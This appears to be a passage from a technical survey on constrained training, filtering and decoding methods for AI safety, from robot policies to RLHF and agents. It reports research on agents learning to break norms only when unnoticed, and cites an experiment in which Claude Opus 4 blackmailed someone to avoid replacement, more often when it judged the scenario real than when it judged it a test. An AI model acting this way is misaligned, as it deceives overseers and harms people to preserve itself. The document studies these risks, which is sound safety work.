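A constrained objective changes what a policy does without a filter, but the change may not extend beyond the conditions under which training measured cost. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that training by reward can teach a system only a price for breaking a norm. Their subject is AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps, and their example is an agent that negotiates by email and must keep private messages confidential. The argument has seven premises:

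1. Training influences a policy only through the reward it assigns to recorded behaviour.
2. A reward can represent a norm only as a cost for breaking it, and an agent weighs costs against gains. A real norm of confidentiality would exclude closing the deal as a reason for disclosure, however valuable the deal.
3. Training charges this cost only when someone or something notices the violation.
4. Training also rewards success, and sometimes only an unnoticed violation can achieve it.
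5. Deployed agents mostly act without anyone scoring them, can often tell whether a violation would be noticed, and may face larger gains than they did in training.
6. For some norms, no gain to the agent's task should justify a violation.
7. Relying on an agent to follow such norms requires evidence of what it does unnoticed, and no such evidence is currently available.

The first two premises imply that a large enough gain can outweigh the norm. With a penalty of 60 points per collision, the delivery drone's short route has an expected penalty of 3 points, more than its 2 points of extra reward. If an urgent delivery raised the extra reward to 5 points, a system that weighs rewards against penalties would take the short route.

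Premises 3 and 4 lead to a second problem. Suppose that in 5% of training episodes the email agent can close the deal only by disclosing a message, and that a fifth of those disclosures would go unnoticed. If a deal is worth 10 points, an agent that discloses only when it would go unnoticed earns 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.1 points more per episode than one that never discloses. Raising the penalty doesn't remove this advantage, because the agent is never penalized.

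Baum and colleagues conclude that, for the norms in premise 6, designers should make violations impossible through controls outside the policy, such as shielding. They think the argument also applies to constrained training, because a Lagrange multiplier sets a penalty that enough reward can outweigh. They accept that giving the norm strict priority would prevent any amount of reward from compensating for a violation. But training would still account only for the violations that someone noticed.

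Baum and colleagues cite an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) to show that current systems can behave differently when they think they are being tested. In the experiment, the language model Claude Opus 4 could avoid being replaced by blackmailing someone. It did so in 55.1% of runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The evidence is mixed, however, as Baum and colleagues also cite Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who looked for a related difference in behaviour in 25 models and found it in only five.

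The best reply is that a policy trained with a penalty need not weigh that penalty when it acts. The collision penalty shaped the drone's policy during training, but the finished policy doesn't recalculate whether a collision is worthwhile. An urgent delivery can't change the drone's route unless the delivery's value is one of the policy's inputs. Premise 3 also fails in many control tasks, because the simulator records every collision and the policy has no input that indicates whether collisions are being recorded.

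Baum and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They limit their claim to agents that choose means to an end, and they concede that something like a genuine constraint might emerge inside a network. But they argue that training does not select for such a constraint and that behavioural tests cannot confirm it. Examining the network's internal computations might confirm it, but they consider these methods unproven, partly because researchers usually validate them against observed behaviour.

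The reply therefore refutes the general claim that reward-based training cannot instil norms, but not the claim about evidence. Tests in a realistic simulator are good evidence of what a constrained drone policy will do in similar conditions if the policy cannot detect whether it is being observed, but they are weaker evidence of what an agent that can recognise a test will do.

### When dependence on a filter matters

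A policy's dependence on its filter does little harm if that filter is reliable and always stays in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each robot policy with the filter used in its training, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

If the filter fails, how much harm follows depends on the policy's own behaviour. Suppose a filter fails on 1% of runs, regardless of how dangerous they are. The first of Gadipudi and colleagues' policies collided in 98.3% of unfiltered episodes, so about 0.98% of all runs would end in a collision. For the policy that collided in 8.0% of unfiltered episodes, the figure would be 0.08%.

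A new setting can make the original filter unavailable or too slow. The filter for Gadipudi and colleagues' robots needs the position and proposed action of every robot. Its computing time rose from 0.3 milliseconds for three robots to 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time between commands. A mask that is easy to compute in a game or simulator, where the program has the exact state, may be unavailable on a real robot.

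Reusing a policy carries a similar risk, because another team may copy it without the filter or continue training it in a different system. In Carr and colleagues' experiment, policies whose shield was suddenly switched off committed 1,867 violations while they continued to learn. Before passing on a policy, engineers can check whether it depends on its filter by running it without the filter in a simulator, including in crowded or unusual states that the filter would normally prevent.

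## Does the comparison hold for language models?

A language model can be treated as a policy whose state is the user's prompt and whose action is the whole answer. Developers often train such policies by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then increases the reward this network gives the language model's answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that RLHF traditionally treats each answer as a single step, so reward and return are the same.

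A filter that rejects a complete answer can discard all of it, including the opening words, and sample another from the model. The filter in the two-route example can't undo the choice to go left, because it acts after that choice. In the ideal case, resampling loses no reward compared with training under the constraint, but this depends on several conditions that deployed language models often don't meet.

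### When filtering whole answers loses nothing

RLHF usually penalises the model for moving away from a *reference model*, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. For a single prompt, training maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward of answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

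Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the best policy by rewriting this objective. Let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

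If only some answers are acceptable, the same calculation works with the sum taken over those answers. The best allowed policy gives each acceptable answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), so acceptable answers keep the relative probabilities they have in π*. Resampling the trained model until an answer passes also keeps those relative probabilities, because it only removes the other answers. The two distributions are therefore identical, and the filtering loss is zero.

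In this example, a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference model | exp(r/β) | After training | After training and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40% | 10 | 80% | 0% |
| Acceptable and detailed | 30% | 3 | 18% | 90% |
| Acceptable but vague | 30% | 1/3 | 2% | 10% |

Training under the constraint multiplies 30% by 3 and 30% by 1/3, which gives 90% and 10%. These add up to 100%, so they appear in the last column without rescaling.

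The constraint still lowers the best value of the objective by β log(1/p) under either method, where p is the share of the trained model's answers that pass the filter. Resampling until an answer passes also takes 1/p answers on average, or five if 20% pass. A system that refuses as soon as the filter rejects an answer avoids the extra computation, but in this example it refuses 80% of the time.

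The penalty for diverging from the reference model keeps resampling practical, because it stops training from putting all the probability on one answer. Halving β in the example squares the numbers in the third column, which lowers the share of acceptable answers to 6.4%. Resampling then takes about 16 answers on average to get an acceptable one.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies the case where the reward is 1 for answers that a checker accepts and 0 for the rest. Among distributions that produce only accepted answers, the filtered reference model is then the closest to the original, and ideal training approaches it as β falls towards zero. If the reference model passes 20% of the time, the filtered model passes 100% of the time, while the ideal trained model passes 40% of the time with β = 1, 97.4% with β = 0.2 and 99.98% with β = 0.1.

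Real training may not reach the ideal distribution, because a network may be unable to represent it. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for a problem with three acceptable answers. One passes 93% of the time and spreads its acceptable answers as the filtered model would. The other passes 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. By Dymetman's figures, the second policy does better on the training objective once β is below about 0.064. Constrained training can therefore lose variety that resampling would have kept.

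Rejection-sampling fine-tuning combines the two approaches by training a model on its own answers after a filter has removed the bad ones. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that this method can overfit to a fixed set of answers and that the filter discards many of a weak model's samples. The paper's alternative draws new answers as the model improves, so more of them pass the filter.

### Limits on average harm

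A strict filter and a constrained objective give different results if the constraint limits only average harm. Dai and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Safe RLHF, in 2023. They trained a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harm. They then used a Lagrange multiplier λ to maximise reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero. Harmful answers have positive costs and harmless ones usually have negative costs, so nine answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9.

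The optimum is now proportional to π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β), where c(y) is the cost. If the harmful answer in the example has a cost of 1, the others have none, and the limit is 0.1, the multiplier λ is about 3.58β. The model then gives the harmful answer 10% of the time, the detailed one 81% and the vague one 9%. A filter can match this if it lets through one harmful answer in 36 at random and resamples the rest. So the equality still holds in principle, but only if the filter leaves as many harmful answers in the final output as the limit allows.

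HC-RLHF, a method by Chittepu and colleagues, adds a safety test to Safe RLHF. During training, it adds a margin for statistical uncertainty to the measured cost. It then uses separate prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the trained model's average cost, and returns no model if the bound exceeds the limit. If the test's statistical assumptions hold and users' prompts resemble the test prompts, the probability of returning a model that exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the designer chooses. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model.

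They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF using the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, reward model and cost model. GPT-4 judged answers to 100 new prompts.

| Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

The lead in harmlessness is small enough that chance could explain it. In another test, both methods met cost limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. The researchers ran this test only once. HC-RLHF's guarantee covers only the average cost.

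In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty on average cost above the limit, much as P3O does in control tasks. Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers also replaced the cost model, so this result does not isolate the effect of the penalty. They chose not to limit the cost of every answer because they expected training against the worst case to be brittle. A filter can check each answer without that difficulty.

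### A limited number of attempts

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that resampling preserves the model's distribution but doesn't guarantee a limit on the number of attempts, and real systems have to stop at some point. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that at least one of K independent answers is acceptable as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the probability that a single answer is acceptable. If 20% of answers pass, five attempts succeed 67% of the time and 20 attempts succeed 99% of the time. If 1% pass, 20 attempts succeed 18% of the time.

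*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general rule for choosing the best of n answers. The number of attempts needed grows with how many times more likely good answers are under the target policy than under the model. For a filtered model, this ratio is 1/p. No method that draws its answers independently can avoid this growth, but Yu and colleagues prove that feeding good answers back into the prompt can reduce the number of attempts needed.

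Training can also reduce the computation needed for later filtering. TailSFT stops training on example answers that the model has already learned well and concentrates on the others. On MBPP+, a programming benchmark, this raised the chance that 16 attempts included a correct program from 74.7% to 78.8%, although the success rate of single attempts fell from 53.0% to 51.4%.

A limited number of attempts also restricts LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), which Chittepu and colleagues proposed in 2026. LARA leaves the language model unchanged, generates 20 answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc. To set λ, the researchers generated 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and searched for the value that would keep the average cost at the limit. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

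| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None found | Not achievable |

As the limit approaches the lowest cost achievable with 20 answers, λ rises steeply and helpfulness has less influence on which answer is chosen. No value of λ meets a limit of −5, because the method can choose only from answers the original model produces.

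The researchers compared LARA with Safe RLHF and a simpler training method, SafeDPO, using the same starting model, preference dataset and 1,024 test prompts for all three. Safe RLHF best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness, both when separate reward and cost models scored the answers and when GPT-4o-mini did. According to the scoring models, LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. GPT-4o-mini rated the two about equally, but its ratings hardly changed with λ. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini does not separate helpfulness from harmlessness well, since its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models.

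Safe RLHF's lead does not contradict the equality, because the derivation concerns filtering a model already trained for reward, whereas LARA selects from a model without that training. LARA also generates 20 answers to every prompt, even when the first is acceptable. A direct test would be to train one model for helpfulness alone, resample its answers with the cost model, and compare it with Safe RLHF under the same limit.

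### Imperfect classifiers

The equality assumes that the filter recognises every unacceptable answer. Suppose it misses 5% of the harmful answers in the three-answer example. Each attempt then has a 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% chance of producing a harmful answer that passes the filter and a 20% chance of producing an acceptable one. If the system refuses after a rejection, 4% of users receive a harmful answer. If it resamples until an answer passes, the share rises to 0.04/0.24, or about 17%, because the filter may miss a harmful answer on each new attempt. Refusing is therefore safer than resampling on prompts that usually lead to harmful answers.

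Classifiers also reject good answers. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model on a refusal to help someone steal government data. The model scored the refusal 0.70 and labelled it unsafe, apparently because it contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". Their own classifier scored it 0.35 and labelled it safe. They attribute part of the problem to training on comparisons, which penalises the less safe of two answers even if both are harmless. These comparisons outnumber the labels for whether each answer is safe, since five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels.

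A filter with this fault discards good answers, and training with the same cost model teaches the language model to avoid them. Filtering and ideal training also accept some bad answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that both leave the mix of accepted answers to a prompt unchanged. If 10% of the accepted answers are bad before ideal training, 10% are bad afterwards.

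Their experiment shows that real training can change this share in either direction. They trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before this training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared the same one, it ended at 16.0% on average, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. With triple the learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

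Li and colleagues explain that all the problems share the network's parameters. If most problems reject a wrong answer, training makes it less likely even on the few that accept it. If most accept it, training makes it more likely on all of them. A post-hoc filter would let the same wrong answers through, but it can't make the model give them more often. The network had only about 100,000 parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to large language models.

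Anthropic has published figures on how much *output classifiers*, which check a model's answers, increase refusals and computing. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an earlier system increased computing by 23% and had a refusal rate of 0.38% in ordinary use. The newer system has a refusal rate of 0.05%, or about one request in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the newer system increases computing by about 1%. It screens every exchange with a check of the model's internal activity that takes little computing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

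### Masking one token at a time

Language models write answers in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A filter can apply action masking to each token instead of waiting for a complete answer. Developers use this method to make a model's output follow a fixed format, such as that of a database query. It avoids discarding whole answers but can change which answers the model gives.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Answers that start with A are acceptable 1% of the time, and those that start with B are acceptable 90% of the time. The probability of an acceptable answer starting with A is then 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability of one starting with B is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Resampling whole answers until one is acceptable therefore gives A with probability 0.009/0.099, or about 9%.

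A mask that acts only at the end can't change the first token. The model still starts with A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces an ending that had only a 1% probability. Every answer is acceptable, but most had a very low probability under the original model. If the model is the ideal trained policy π*, the filtering loss, measured by the training objective, is β times the divergence between the masked and resampled distributions, or about 1.84β. Resampling has no such loss, but it needs about ten attempts per answer on average.

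*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula. Masking divides the probability of a finished answer by the product of its α values, where α is the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. In the example, masking multiplies the probability of acceptable answers by 100 if they start with A, but by only 1.11 if they start with B. Resampling multiplies both by the same factor, 10.1. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives the same distortion by comparing two valid answers, whose masking factors generally differ.

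An exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the probability that the answer will end acceptably if that token is chosen. This gives A a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 and B a weight of 0.1 × 0.9, the same proportions that resampling produces. According to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), computing these probabilities exactly is infeasible because it requires considering every possible continuation. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps resampling exact but wastes fewer attempts by using information about invalid beginnings from earlier attempts.

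Ordinary masking may not produce a valid answer. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a model that keeps opening brackets until it runs out of space to close them. Each bracket is allowed because a longer answer could still close it. Their stricter mask permits a token only if the answer can still be completed within the available length. A second version also uses a simpler statistical model to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. They generate several partial answers in parallel and repeatedly copy the more promising ones. This procedure needed far fewer partial answers to approach the resampled distribution with their masks than with ordinary masking.

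*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to harmful answers. Its filter estimates V, the probability that a partial answer will be safe if the original model finishes it. A token passes only if V would be at least c, a threshold the designer sets. In the example, A has a value of 0.01 and B has 0.9, so a filter with c = 0.5 blocks A immediately.

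| Method | Answers starting with A | Answers starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90% | 10% |
| Mask at the end only | 90% | 10% |
| Resampling whole answers | 9% | 91% |
| Value filter with c = 0.5 | 0% | 100% |

The value filter avoids the bad beginning but also loses the few acceptable answers that start with A.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that the filtered model is at least as likely as the original to give a safe answer to any prompt. The value of a partial answer is the average of its values after each possible next token. Blocking tokens with values below c removes the lowest values, so the average cannot fall, and the same argument applies at every later token. At any point the filtered answer can reach, the probability of a safe ending is at least c. The proof requires that the values are exact and that at least one token passes the filter at every step.

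They also limit how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. If the original model is safe with probability p on every prompt, the filter changes at most a share

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

of its safe answers. With p = 0.9, the bound is 11% for c = 0.5 and 4.8% for c = 0.3.

In practice, a small network estimates the values, so the researchers set the threshold using a separate set of safe answers. At each step, the program draws several tokens and takes the first that meets the threshold, or the one with the highest value if none does. Controlled decoding, the comparison method, makes tokens with higher values more likely but blocks none. The table gives the share of harmless answers on three sets of prompts.

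| Prompts | Original model | Controlled decoding | Value filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The improvements over the original model are clear, but the lead over controlled decoding partly reflects the settings used for controlled decoding. The researchers ran it at the weakest of the five strengths they had tried, to match the two methods' average values. The same language model labelled the value network's training data and judged the final answers, so the filter may have learned some of that judge's mistakes. The experiment did not include a model trained under a safety constraint.

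### Agents that act over many steps

Unlike a model that writes a single answer, an AI agent takes actions that have effects before the task is finished. Suppose an agent books business trips and may not choose a hotel above the employer's price limit. It usually starts by buying a non-refundable flight to a city where almost every hotel is too expensive. A filter can reject one hotel after another, but it can't recover the money spent on the flight. Resampling each action separately has the same weakness as masking only the last token.

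If the agent plans the trip before paying for anything, the filter can reject the whole plan and ask for another. The plan then works like a single answer, so the equality applies again if prices and vacancies do not change before the agent books. Similarly, a coding agent can work on a copy of a program and discard the copy if it fails a check. This approach does not work once an agent has done something it cannot undo, such as sending an email.

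Resampling also takes more compute as tasks get longer. If each of 50 steps has an independent 98% chance of passing, a complete run passes 36% of the time, so the system needs almost three runs on average to get one that passes. With 200 such steps, it needs about 57.
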